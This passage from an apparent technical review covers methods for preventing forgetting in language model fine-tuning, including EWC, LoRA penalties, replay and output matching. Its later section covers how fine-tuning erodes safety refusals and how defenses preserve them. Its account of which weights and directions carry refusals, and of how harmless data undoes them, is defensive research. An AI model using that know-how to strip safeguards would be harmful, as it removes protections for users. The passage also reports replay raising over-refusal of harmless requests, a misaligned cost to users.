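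The second conflict concerns the preservation text, which affects AlphaEdit only through the projector. If the projector does almost nothing, the choice of text should not matter, yet Kwon and colleagues found a difference of 69 points. Several differences between the experiments could explain this:

- **Measures.** Yang and colleagues tested the projector's removal only on edited and related facts. The difference that Kwon and colleagues found was in mathematics and programming.
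- **Number of edits.** Yang and colleagues made 975. On Qwen3-8B, AlphaEdit with Wikipedia declined sharply only after about 1,000 single edits.
- **Order of edits.** Yang and colleagues used batches of 100. Kwon and colleagues used either one large batch or single edits, and single edits did more damage.
- **Threshold.** Kwon and colleagues chose it separately for each model from values between 0.02 and 0.0005. The lower values block more directions, so the projector may have been further from the identity than in Yang and colleagues' tests.

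A projector close to the identity can also matter a lot if it blocks the right few directions. Suppose the average squared component along some direction is 100 for arithmetic text but 0.001 for Wikipedia text, and a projector computed from Wikipedia doesn't block that direction. A change of length 0.1 along it disturbs outputs by an average square of 0.00001 on Wikipedia text and 1 on arithmetic. Tests on encyclopedic facts would show nothing wrong, and the projector would look almost the same if it did block that direction.

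This account is plausible but untested. To test it directly, one could remove AlphaEdit's projector in Kwon and colleagues' setting, make thousands of edits and measure the GSM8K score. If the score matched the 10.9% obtained with the Wikipedia projector, that projector would indeed have no effect, and the gain from self-generated text would come from a few well-chosen directions.

Even then, it would remain unclear why CrispEdit preserved mathematics with Wikipedia text alone. After the same 3,000 edits, CrispEdit scored 76.0% on GSM8K and AlphaEdit scored 45.5%, although both drew their preservation data from Wikipedia. The output factor may compensate for unsuitable text, since it can protect outputs that mathematics also depends on. The choice of layers may also explain the result, because fine-tuning one selected layer preserved mathematics without any preservation text. Running both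 methods on the same layers, with each kind of text in turn, would separate these explanations.

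## Fisher penalties in language model fine-tuning (from 2025)

Fact editors change a few layers to insert known answers. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight over thousands of steps, and the behavior to protect is much broader, including mathematics, programming, general knowledge and following instructions. Researchers have returned to elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to protect this behavior. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) trained language models to translate and found that EWC preserved general abilities best of eleven methods. It is unclear how much of that success comes from the Fisher weights, because few experiments include a well-tuned uniform penalty. Output matching worked better than EWC in one direct test, where the text used for matching resembled the knowledge to be kept.

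### Data, memory and the strength of the penalty

Because most developers don't release their pretraining data, researchers estimate the Fisher information from a substitute. Scholz and colleagues used Tülu 3, a public collection of instructions and answers. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) used questions that the model could already answer. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) used models that the researchers had pretrained themselves, so they could take fresh text from the source of the pretraining data.

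RecAdam, a 2020 method for fine-tuning language models such as BERT, starts from the same derivation as EWC. Because the pretraining data was again unavailable, it replaces the Fisher values with a single constant, so the penalty weights all parameters equally.

EWC also needs extra memory because it stores two more numbers for each weight, its old value and its importance. For a model with 8 billion weights, the old values take 16 GB as 16-bit numbers and the importances take 32 GB as 32-bit numbers. In a common setup, training with Adam already takes about 128 GB for the weights, gradients and running averages, so EWC increases memory use by more than a third. Output matching also needs the old model, but not the importances. Replay needs neither, though it uses part of each training step for old text.

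The Fisher values are tiny. The diagonal entries add up to the average squared length of the gradient, so if that average is 1, the average entry in a model with 8 billion weights is about 10⁻¹⁰. Moving every weight by 0.001 then gives a penalty of ½λ × 10⁻⁶. With λ = 1, this is 0.0000005, far too small to influence training on a loss of around 1, but with λ = 100,000 it is 0.05.

Researchers therefore use large values of λ, but these are hard to compare across papers. Li and colleagues left the Fisher values unnormalized and tried λ from 1,000 to 40,000. Scholz and colleagues settled on 100 in one experiment and 1,000 in others, and Kaplan and colleagues tried values up to 100,000. *When Synthetic Data Hurts* (Murtaza, Nie and colleagues, 2026) divides the whole penalty by the number of trainable weights, which makes it smaller still. Researchers therefore have to search for a suitable λ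 in each new setup, and each value they try requires a full fine-tuning run.

### Importance weights for a low-rank update

LoRA avoids some of the memory use. It keeps the original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is the change added to W₀. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Because W₀ stays in memory, a penalty centered on the original weights needs no extra copy of them.

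Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, combined LoRA with EWC. Their method, EWC-LoRA, trains one low-rank update shared by all tasks and protects it with an EWC penalty, whereas other low-rank continual learning methods typically assign a separate module to each task. The storage and compute needed to run the model therefore don't grow with the number of tasks. EWC-LoRA estimates importance for the full weight matrix, although only the low-rank update changes.

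Importances computed for the entries of B and A instead can be misleading. If Γ is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the full matrix, then by the chain rule the gradient with respect to A is BᵀΓ. LoRA normally starts with B = 0, so at the original model every entry of A has zero gradient, and hence zero importance, however much the old behavior depends on the matrix.

The split between B and A is also arbitrary. With a single weight, B = 2 and A = 3 give the same change as B = 6 and A = 1, so the two models behave identically. A uniform penalty on the two factors, measured from zero, would nevertheless be almost three times as large for the second pair (37 against 13, before any constant). A penalty on the product,

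(λ/2) Σᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ(BA)ᵢⱼ²,

is the same for both. It does bring back some of the memory cost, because F has as many entries as the full matrix if the program stores one value per weight.

Zheng and colleagues report that their method balances old and new tasks better than existing low-rank methods. They tested it on tasks that a pretrained model learns in sequence, which is an easier case for EWC because the data for each old task is available when its importances are computed.

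Wiest tested EWC on such a sequence of language tasks, using Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights. EWC raised the final score from 57.6 to 59.7 and reduced forgetting from 11.4 to 7.6 points. A variant that corrects for the size of each example's error and gives extra weight to examples with unusual gradients scored 62.7 and reduced forgetting to 0.5 points. These figures are for the best configuration of each method, so they probably overstate what a user would get without the same search.

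### Fisher penalties and replay with the same data

Preserving general abilities from pretraining is a harder test. Scholz and colleagues grouped their eleven methods by what each one anchors the model to: auxiliary data that represents the old abilities, a model's outputs on the new training data, or the original weights. They placed EWC in the first group because it computes its importances from auxiliary data, even though its penalty acts on weights.

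They first fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on about a million sentence pairs to translate Amharic, Arabic or Spanish into English. Across 95 runs, they varied the settings of each method and measured translation quality and the average score on eight general benchmarks. Plain fine-tuning lowered the general score by 6.3 to 8.1 points, while EWC lowered it by at most 2.5. For almost every setting of another method, EWC did better on both measures at some value of λ. This is stronger evidence than a comparison at one setting, because a method can always reduce forgetting by learning less.

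They then used the most promising settings to train a model with 8 billion weights to translate between Spanish and English. The last column of the table gives the average score for following instructions about a translation's formality, grammatical gender and length.

| Method | Translation quality | General benchmarks | Translation instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.0 | 66.8 | 71.1 |
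| Plain fine-tuning | 87.0 | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| EWC, importances from instruction data | 87.0 | 65.1 | 35.3 |
| Replay of instruction data | 86.9 | 60.0 | 34.5 |
| Replay of instruction data and translation instructions | 87.0 | 60.6 | 67.0 |
| Output matching on translation data | 86.9 | 57.8 | 32.1 |
| LoRA | 86.9 | 61.3 | 33.2 |
| Selective pull toward the original weights | 86.8 | 60.2 | 53.3 |

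EWC lost 1.7 points on the general benchmarks, while plain fine-tuning lost 11.0. With Arabic, the losses were 0.7 and 8.3 points.

The comparison between EWC and replay is reasonably fair, since both drew on the same instruction data, and EWC did 5 points better using only 10,000 examples. But replay trained the model to reproduce answers it had not written, which can itself change the model, while EWC used those answers only to measure gradients.

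The table does not show whether the Fisher weights matter, because Scholz and colleagues did not test an ordinary uniform penalty. The closest method, the selective pull in the last row, differs from EWC in more than the weighting, because it moves a group of weights back toward its original values only when a test on the gradient suggests that the update is heading toward higher loss. Scholz and colleagues also reused the smaller model's settings for the larger one with only slight retuning, so some of the weaker methods might have done better after a full search.

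Li and colleagues matched the data for replay and EWC even more closely. They pretrained models with 30 million to 600 million weights and fine-tuned them on four datasets covering mathematics, instructions and music. For replay, they replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of the fine-tuning text with text from the pretraining source. For EWC, they estimated the Fisher values from 100 batches of that same text and tried four values of λ. They also varied the learning rate for both methods.

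Replay and EWC both reduced forgetting. Li and colleagues were asking whether AdamW, a version of Adam, or Muon, a newer optimizer, produces models that are easier to fine-tune, not which of the two methods worked better. With enough pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW offered the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. AdamW kept this advantage with both replay and EWC, except on one dataset at the largest amount of pretraining data under EWC. On two datasets, though, either method could raise the amount of pretraining data needed for this advantage from 80 to 320 tokens per weight.

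### When new training acts on the same behavior

EWC failed almost completely on the translation instructions. For example, the original model could produce a formal Spanish translation on request, but after fine-tuning with EWC it often used the informal "contigo". On average, EWC scored only 3 points higher than plain fine-tuning on such instructions.

General instruction data may be poor preservation data here because it contains few requests of this kind, so Scholz and colleagues estimated the importances from 1,600 examples of the translation instructions instead. The score on those instructions stayed at 34.8, and the general score fell to 58.1. Importance was also distributed across layers in nearly the same way for both kinds of data, mostly in the first six layers and the last one.

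They suggest that the new training explains the difference. A moderate penalty can hold the weights behind mathematics or programming in place because translation data pushes on them only weakly. The same data pushes constantly on the weights that control how the model translates, and even an important weight can move far if the new task pushes it hard enough, as the analysis of EWC's training steps showed.

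This remains a hypothesis, because Scholz and colleagues did not measure how far individual weights moved. They also list the same λ of 1,000 for every source of importances. Fisher values from the translation examples may have differed in overall size from the others, so the same λ may have been too small or too large for them.

Replay preserved the instructions when the training data included examples of them, but the protection was narrow. Adding only grammatical gender examples raised accuracy on gender instructions from 17.8% with plain fine-tuning to 77.9%, but accuracy on formality instructions fell slightly. When the added examples used different prompt wording from the test, the average score on translation instructions fell from 67.0 to 33.7. Scholz and colleagues conclude that part of the gain came from memorizing prompts.

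The selective pull toward the original weights kept a score of 53.3 without any examples. Its penalty depends on the current gradient instead of a fixed importance estimate. This difference may explain its advantage, but the experiment does not test it in isolation.

### Fisher weights and a uniform penalty

Kaplan and colleagues tested both kinds of weighting on factual knowledge. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not. During fine-tuning, they tested it on other questions of the same kinds that it had answered reliably before. Accuracy on these questions rose to about 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it memorized the new facts. When the training data contained no new facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

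| Method | Held-out facts still known | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay, a pull toward zero | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Uniform penalty | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Output matching | 90.8% | 93.4% |

EWC kept 1.7 points more of the old knowledge than the uniform penalty, but this does not show that Fisher weights are better. Kaplan and colleagues searched for the best λ for EWC, but they set the uniform penalty's λ so that the penalty's gradient was about as large as that of output matching. The uniform penalty also pulled the weights toward a snapshot from early in fine-tuning rather than toward the original model. Searching for the best λ for the uniform penalty might close the gap or widen it.

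The advantage of output matching over EWC is more convincing, because both methods were tuned and had access to questions the model already knew. A stronger EWC penalty raised accuracy on held-out facts to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new facts.

Uniform and Fisher penalties tied in the comparison by Murtaza and colleagues, who trained a model with 600 million weights to find relevant skills (short written procedures for AI agents) in a library of 34,396. Most of the training tasks were synthetic. The score was the share of correct skills among the model's first ten results.

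| Method | Synthetic tasks | Real tasks, first set | Real tasks, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.4% | 54.9% | 85.0% |
| "Aggressive" LoRA, no penalty | 57.7% | 50.7% | 65.0% |
| Gentle LoRA, uniform penalty | 60.8% | 54.0% | 85.0% |
| Gentle LoRA, EWC | 60.7% | 54.0% | 85.0% |
| Gentle LoRA, output matching | 60.8% | 54.0% | 85.0% |
| Gentle LoRA, no penalty | 61.0% | 53.9% | 85.0% |

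Murtaza and colleagues credit the penalties with preventing forgetting, but the last row, from a separate sweep in their appendix, contradicts this. The aggressive run had twice the rank and four times the learning rate of the gentle runs, and it adapted more layers. Those differences explain the result, since the gentle settings retained just as much without any penalty. The tie is therefore no evidence about which penalty is best, and testing a penalty requires a baseline with the same learning rate, rank and layers.

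The penalties may also have been too weak to have an effect. Murtaza and colleagues averaged the uniform and Fisher penalties over all trainable weights and applied them to the LoRA factors separately, which EWC-LoRA avoids. The two sets of real tasks also contained only 21 and 10 tasks. The pattern was the same on six larger public retrieval datasets, where the gentle runs stayed close to the original model and the aggressive ones did worse.

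### Why overlapping facts interfere

Kaplan and colleagues explain forgetting using the associative memory model from fact editing. A training step on a new fact with key k₁ adds a term of the form rk₁ᵀ to the weights, which disturbs each old fact in proportion to the overlap between that fact's key and k₁. As these disturbances accumulate, the model forgets an old fact once a wrong answer scores higher than the right one.

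To test this, they taught the model the countries of invented places. Some names recombined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After 10,000 new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points with the realistic names and 2.1 points with the identifiers. Two intermediate kinds of name caused losses of 7.2 and 3.8 points, with the larger loss from the kind that was more similar to real cities inside the original model. After a million new facts, the losses were 39 points with realistic names and about 4 with identifiers. The model learned all the new facts with every kind of name, so neither the number of facts nor the amount of learning can explain the difference.

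A uniform penalty on the change rk₁ᵀ is proportional to ‖r‖²‖k₁‖² whether or not k₁ overlaps any old key, so it cannot discourage harmful changes more than harmless ones. In this experiment, too, a uniform penalty left forgetting near 10 points, and a stronger one reduced forgetting only by hindering the learning of new facts.

Kaplan and colleagues extend this explanation to all penalties on weights, but it does not rule out importance weights in general. If C is the second moment of the old keys, the weighted penalty is proportional to ‖r‖²k₁ᵀCk₁, which grows with the overlap. The diagonal approximation can lose this information. Suppose every old key is (1, 1). With the full matrix, k₁ᵀCk₁ is 4 for a new key of (1, 1), which overlaps completely with the old ones, and 0 for a new key of (1, −1), which does not overlap at all. With only the diagonal, it is 2 for both. This could be why EWC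 did little better than the uniform penalty. A K-FAC penalty, which keeps these interactions, would be the natural test, but Kaplan and colleagues did not include one.

Output matching acts directly on the model's answers, and the relative probabilities of the plausible answers matter most. When Kaplan and colleagues matched only the 76 most likely tokens at each position, forgetting fell to about 3 points, the same as with the full vocabulary. Matching 76 random tokens left forgetting at about 10 points.

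### Choosing the text for output matching

Output matching nearly eliminated forgetting for Kaplan and colleagues but recovered only 2 of the 11 points lost in the translation experiment. Both groups applied it to the new training data. The model already knew half of the questions Kaplan and colleagues used, and they covered the same kinds of facts as the held-out test. The translation data contained nothing like the general benchmarks. Scholz and colleagues point out that a penalty computed on translation inputs does not constrain the model's answers to other prompts.

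The comparison of EWC with output matching is unequal because EWC's importances came from general instruction data, while output matching used only translations. A fair test would use the same general text for both methods and search for the best strength of each.

Marek and colleagues applied output matching to general text but did not compare it with EWC. They fine-tuned an instruction-following Llama model with 1 billion weights on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. To obtain old text, they sampled from the original model, prompting it with only its beginning-of-text marker. It produced scientific abstracts, stories and program code, much like pretraining data. A KL penalty on this text almost completely prevented drops in scores on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. Public text from another model's training data worked equally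 well.

Ordinary replay was less reliable. Training the model to predict the next token of the public text caused more forgetting than plain fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues suggest that this forced the model to learn a new kind of text, while the KL penalty only required its predictions to stay the same. The same problem may have made replay less effective in the translation experiment, where the instruction data also came from outside the model.

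On text sampled from the original model, next-token prediction and a KL penalty toward that model have the same gradient on average. The gradient from next-token prediction is noisier because it treats each sampled token as the only right answer, while the KL penalty uses the original model's full distribution at each position. A December 2025 method called approximate replay combines the two objectives by mixing in text from a public collection that resembles the pretraining data and adding a KL penalty toward the original model.

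Rehearsal can also save training time. A low learning rate reduces forgetting, but in experiments by Marek and colleagues, training with one took proportionally more steps to reach the same performance on new data. Rehearsal let them use a high learning rate without much forgetting, which makes up for some of the time spent processing old text.

No choice of text or penalty helps a model with no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained two models with 6 million weights each on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a KL penalty on self-generated text. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The other was pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight, and every improvement in its Spanish made its English worse. Larger models pretrained to the same loss forgot less, with or without the penalty.

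## Keeping safety training intact (from 2025)

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but models can forget this training too. Companies and users often fine-tune a model for their own task, and it may then answer requests it used to refuse, even if the new data is harmless. Researchers usually measure this with the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. From 2025, they tried to protect refusals with Fisher penalties and projections. In the broadest direct comparison, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protected refusals far less well than methods that kept a few hundred safety examples.

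### Why harmless data weakens refusals

Harmless training data usually contains only helpful answers, so the new loss doesn't reward refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly refusals disappear. They gave Llama-3.1 (8 billion weights) 256 extra safety examples, after which it refused every harmful request in their test. They then fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers.

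| Fine-tuning | Attack success, 100 examples | Attack success, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| All weights | 85.7% | 74.8% | 52.5% | 30.6% |
| LoRA | 24.5% | 58.8% | 67.5% | 64.5% |

Full fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples made the model answer most harmful requests. Guo and colleagues stress that general knowledge suffered much less, but a loss of 14 points on MMLU is large, and after 5,000 examples the model scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Their settings for full fine-tuning were evidently harsh. LoRA preserved general knowledge, but attack success still rose to 58.8% with more data.

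The fine-tuned model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to zero after the 100-example run. Starting each answer with a fixed apology lowered attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% without changing any weights. Guo and colleagues read off which words each layer favored for a harmful request. The scores of words that begin a refusal still rose through the layers, but those of words that begin a helpful answer rose more. They conclude that fine-tuning disrupts the last step, from recognizing a harmful request to refusing it.

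Guo and colleagues tested whether the damage to safety training comes from a few unusual training examples whose gradients conflict with it, as earlier work had claimed. When they trained on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, attack success was 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for random examples. Conflict therefore makes the damage worse but isn't necessary for it.

The damage varies widely with the data and the training method. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on 100 school mathematics problems and had another model rate its answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The average was 1.11 before fine-tuning, 1.10 after LoRA and 1.38 after full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Qwen3 (1.7 billion weights) on the same problems raised the average from 1.24 to more than 3.4 with either method.

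### Where safety sits in the weights

If refusals depended on only a few weights, a weighted penalty could protect them while leaving most weights free to change. The best-known evidence for this dependence is in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024). According to Springer and colleagues, it found that altering a particular 3% of the weights made a model's safety collapse, while altering a random 3% had almost no effect.

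This shows that refusals depend on those weights, but changes to the other 97% may still do harm. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, froze the weights most relevant to safety in a Llama-2 model and fine-tuned the rest. The average attack success rate was 53.8% with nothing frozen, 34.0% with 10% of the weights frozen and 18.4% with half of them frozen. Fine-tuning the remaining weights could therefore still undo part of the safety training. Kim and colleagues also cite evidence that the directions important for safety overlap substantially with those important for general usefulness.

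Safety looks more concentrated when researchers measure directions instead of single weights. Guo and colleagues computed the empirical Fisher from 100 harmful requests with refusals as labels, and again from 100 science questions. In each layer they kept the 64 largest eigenvalues. The largest made up 49% of their sum for refusals and 27% for science questions. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) similarly found that the gradient from one refusal example lies in nearly the same few directions as the average gradient over many examples.

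Springer and colleagues estimated a Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers and also found that a few directions dominate. But a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, however large it is, so part of this pattern is guaranteed. Guo and colleagues' comparison is more informative because it used equal numbers of examples for both kinds of behavior.

Guo and colleagues also found that extra safety training lowered the largest Fisher eigenvalues for refusals by a factor of about 100 in most layers. They take this to mean that the loss became flatter around the new weights. The drop may also be the effect seen earlier in image classifiers, where importances almost vanish once a model is confident. If so, an EWC penalty computed after this training gives refusals little protection unless λ is very large.

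After 100 harmless examples, the largest eigenvalue in one of the last layer's matrices rose 11.2-fold for refusals, compared with about 1.2-fold for science questions. Guo and colleagues think this sharpening caused the collapse. It could equally be a symptom, because refusal labels produce large gradients again once the model assigns refusals a low probability. But this doesn't explain why the middle layers kept getting flatter, so something specific to the last layers may also be involved.

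They also tried to show that the last layer is responsible by copying its output from the original model into the fine-tuned one at the first word of the answer. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. That result was nearly guaranteed, though, because only a normalization and one more matrix separate that output from the word probabilities.

### Splitting the update in two

Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, built a Fisher penalty into LoRA. Their method, AlignGuard-LoRA, splits the low-rank update ΔW into a safety-critical part and a task part and penalizes each separately:

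1. Compute the empirical Fisher F and keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Let P be the projection onto them.
2. Split the update into ΔW_A = PΔW, which should contain whatever affects safety, and ΔW_T = (I − P)ΔW, which is left for the task.
3. Train LoRA's two factors to minimize

task loss + λ_A‖F^½ΔW_A‖² + λ_T‖H^½ΔW_T‖² + λ_NC × overlap.

The first penalty is the usual quadratic with F as the importance matrix, applied only to the most important directions. For example, if F = diag(9, 1) and one direction is kept, an update of (0.5, 0.5) splits into (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), and the Fisher term is 9 × 0.5² = 2.25. EWC would add another 0.25 for the second weight. AlignGuard-LoRA instead applies the task penalty to that weight, using a matrix H that the user can choose.

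The overlap term keeps the two parts separate. They are perpendicular by construction, but perpendicular changes can still alter the same weights, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do. One component of the term penalizes the two parts for changing the same individual weights, and the other encourages them to differ in overall direction. A number α sets the balance between the two components.

A more basic doubt concerns F, which Das and colleagues define using the gradient of the task loss. If that is the loss on the new task, the largest eigenvalues mark the directions that matter most for learning it. Penalizing movement along those directions would slow learning, and would protect refusals only if refusals depended on the same directions. Das and colleagues did check for this overlap, and found that even small movements along the top eigenvectors significantly lowered refusal accuracy. The natural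 comparison would be with a matrix computed from refusals, as EWC's derivation requires.

In its main test, the AlignGuard-LoRA paper fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on a range of language tasks and measured refusals with DriftCheck, its own set of 5,000 harmless and 5,000 harmful one-line prompts. In the best case, AlignGuard-LoRA reduced the loss of safety by 50% compared with standard LoRA and full fine-tuning. Its task scores stayed close to theirs. The comparison included neither a uniform penalty nor replay, so the improvement may come from penalizing the update at all rather than from the Fisher weights.

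Das and colleagues also added the three penalties one at a time, and task scores rose at each step. This is surprising because penalties restrict learning, and the task scores don't show which penalty protects refusals. The researchers acknowledge that results depend on the penalty strengths λ_A and λ_T, the number of directions kept and α, all of which a user would have to tune.

### Protecting directions instead of weights

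Null-space projection applies to safety as it does to fact editing, with harmful requests as the preservation data. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) introduces GuardSpace, which projects each LoRA update so that the layer's outputs on harmful requests stay the same. GuardSpace also uses the second moment of the layer's inputs to initialize LoRA in directions that matter little for safety. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) instead confines safety training to directions that general abilities don't use.

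Kim and colleagues developed a related method, WSR-Tune, and tested it on several model families. It first changes the coordinates in which it describes the weights, and then freezes the most important ones:

1. Run harmful requests with their refusals through the model and compute the second moment of each layer's inputs.
2. Find its eigenvectors, the columns of a matrix U, and rewrite the layer's weights W as W̃ = WU.
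3. Add up the absolute gradient of the refusal loss for every entry of W̃, and freeze the top 10% of entries in each layer.
4. Fine-tune the remaining entries on the new task.

An example with two weights shows why the new coordinates help. Suppose a layer computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both inputs are always 1 on harmful requests, so the two weights are equally important. If training freezes w₁ and raises w₂ by 0.5, the output on every harmful request changes by 0.5. In the new coordinates, one number describes movement along (1, 1) and the other movement along (1, −1). Freezing the first still fixes only one number out of two, but it keeps the output on harmful requests unchanged, because training can then only raise one weight and lower the other by the same amount. Freezing individual weights has the same weakness as the diagonal approximation, but with a hard constraint instead of a penalty.

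Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They tested it on harmful requests, either stated directly or disguised by one of three automated methods, and averaged the four attack success rates.

| Method | Average attack success | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Freezing important weights | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| Freezing after the change of coordinates (WSR-Tune) | 6.9% | 39.0% |

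Most of the benefit came from freezing important weights. Changing coordinates lowered attack success by a further 2.3 points, but also lowered mathematics performance by 1.4 points. The change of coordinates mattered much more in the experiment with the 53.8% baseline, where freezing 10% of the original weights left attack success at 34.0% and freezing 10% of the new coordinates left it at 14.7%.

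WSR-Tune also did better than mixing safety examples into the training data, which left average attack success at 13.6%. Both methods stopped every direct request, but WSR-Tune stopped more of the disguised ones, which the safety examples probably matched less well. There was less room for improvement on newer models. When Llama-3.1 was trained on harder mathematics, attack success was 9.3% with plain fine-tuning, 6.2% with safety examples and 5.6% with WSR-Tune. The test counted any answer that didn't open with a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, but Kim and colleagues report the same pattern when another model judged the answers.

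### EWC and stored safety examples

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated safety as the first task in a continual learning sequence and compared six methods for preserving it. They first trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that only looked harmful. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on harmless data for one of three tasks: answering GSM8K questions, classifying film reviews, or writing Python code.

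The six methods differ in what they retain from the safety training:

- **EWC** keeps the safety-trained weights and their Fisher importances.
- **Learning without forgetting** keeps the model's last hidden layer close to that of the safety-trained model, using only the new task's data.
- **Dark experience replay** stores safety examples together with the safety-trained model's outputs, and penalizes differences from those outputs.
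- **A-GEM** computes the gradient of the loss on stored safety examples at each step. If a step would raise that loss, it removes the part responsible.
- **Refresh learning** replays stored safety examples and adds a brief step that deliberately unlearns less important information.
- **MagMax** merges the weight changes from the two training stages afterwards, keeping the larger change for each weight.

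The table gives attack success averaged over three sets of harmful requests, and the share of task problems solved on the first attempt.

| Method | Stored safety examples | Attack success after GSM8K | GSM8K solved | Attack success after code | Code solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | no | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | no | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| MagMax | no | 16.0% | 22.8% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
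| Learning without forgetting | no | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | yes | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Dark experience replay | yes | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Refresh learning | yes | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.0% | 20.1% |

EWC's penalty was too weak on GSM8K, where it left attack success at 44.8%. On code it prevented most of the damage to refusals but was too strong, cutting the share of problems solved from 20.7% to 8.5%. Tuning λ separately for each task might have given a better balance. The comparison also lacks a uniform penalty, so it can't show whether the Fisher weights helped.

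The three best methods had an advantage because they used safety examples throughout fine-tuning. They stored one for every 20 examples in the new data, which came to 250 for GSM8K and 500 for code. EWC used safety data only once, to compute its importances. A company that did the safety training itself can keep such examples with little effort, but someone fine-tuning another developer's model may have none.

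Learning without forgetting reached 2.7% without stored examples, so they can't explain the whole gap. The model trained with it also learned the least mathematics, so some of its safety may come from having changed less. In the translation experiment, by contrast, matching outputs on the new data did little to preserve general abilities. Refusals may be easier to preserve with output matching because much of the damage seems to occur in the last step before the answer.

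When 10% of the new data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers, attack success after training on GSM8K rose to 16.6% for A-GEM but stayed at 2.3% for dark experience replay and 2.7% for learning without forgetting. At 20% harmful data, attack success rose to 55.6% for learning without forgetting, probably because too little ordinary data was left for its penalty to be effective, but only to 3.5% for dark experience replay. At 10% harmful data, cutting the stored examples from 250 to 50 made little difference to dark experience replay, and attack success was 3.5%.

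Replay also made the model refuse more harmless requests, which attack success doesn't measure. In the same 10% setting, the model trained with dark experience replay refused 14.4% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 3.0% for learning without forgetting and 1.3% for plain fine-tuning.

Alssum and colleagues confirmed that dark experience replay works well on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, but they tested EWC only on LLaMA2-7B, a model from 2023. Using LoRA may have made EWC less effective, because importances for LoRA's separate factors can be misleading. The importances may also have been very small because the model was nearly certain of its refusals, as in Guo and colleagues' measurements. The result is therefore strong evidence against this implementation of EWC but weaker evidence against Fisher penalties in general.

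### Weighting activations and outputs

Importance-weighted penalties can also apply to changes in a model's activations instead of its parameters. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, did this for guard models, which screen requests before they reach another model. They identified the 32 directions in each chosen layer that best separate harmful from harmless requests, and penalized changes in activations along those directions while fine-tuning on Alpaca.

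They call the importance weights Fisher information, but each weight is the average squared activation along its direction and involves no gradient. It therefore measures how strongly the model uses a direction, not how much the output depends on it. The formula also multiplies the activation change by the weight before squaring, so doubling a direction's weight quadruples the penalty for the same change.

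The guard model Granite Guardian refused 85% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, none after plain fine-tuning and 75% after fine-tuning with the penalty. The test had only 20 requests, so each one accounts for 5 points. In a larger test of another guard model, WildGuard, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time before fine-tuning, 17.1% after plain fine-tuning and 3.6% with the penalty. The penalty clearly helps, but the published results don't compare it with a penalty that weights the same directions equally. The method also uses 80 safety prompts throughout training, which makes it closer to replay than to EWC.

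*RefusalGuard* (2026) likewise penalizes changes in the directions linked to refusals. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) instead applies importance weights to the model's output. It scores every token in the vocabulary by its relevance to safe behavior, selects the highest-scoring ones, and penalizes KL divergence from the original model more strongly for more relevant tokens. This fits the finding that harmless fine-tuning disturbs the choice between starting a refusal and starting a helpful answer, since that choice involves only a few tokens.

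### Can a safe start still lead to damage?

Springer and colleagues argue that many of these defenses have a blind spot. Fine-tuning may begin in a direction that doesn't affect safety at all, and then bend toward one that does. They state three conditions, together called the alignment instability condition:

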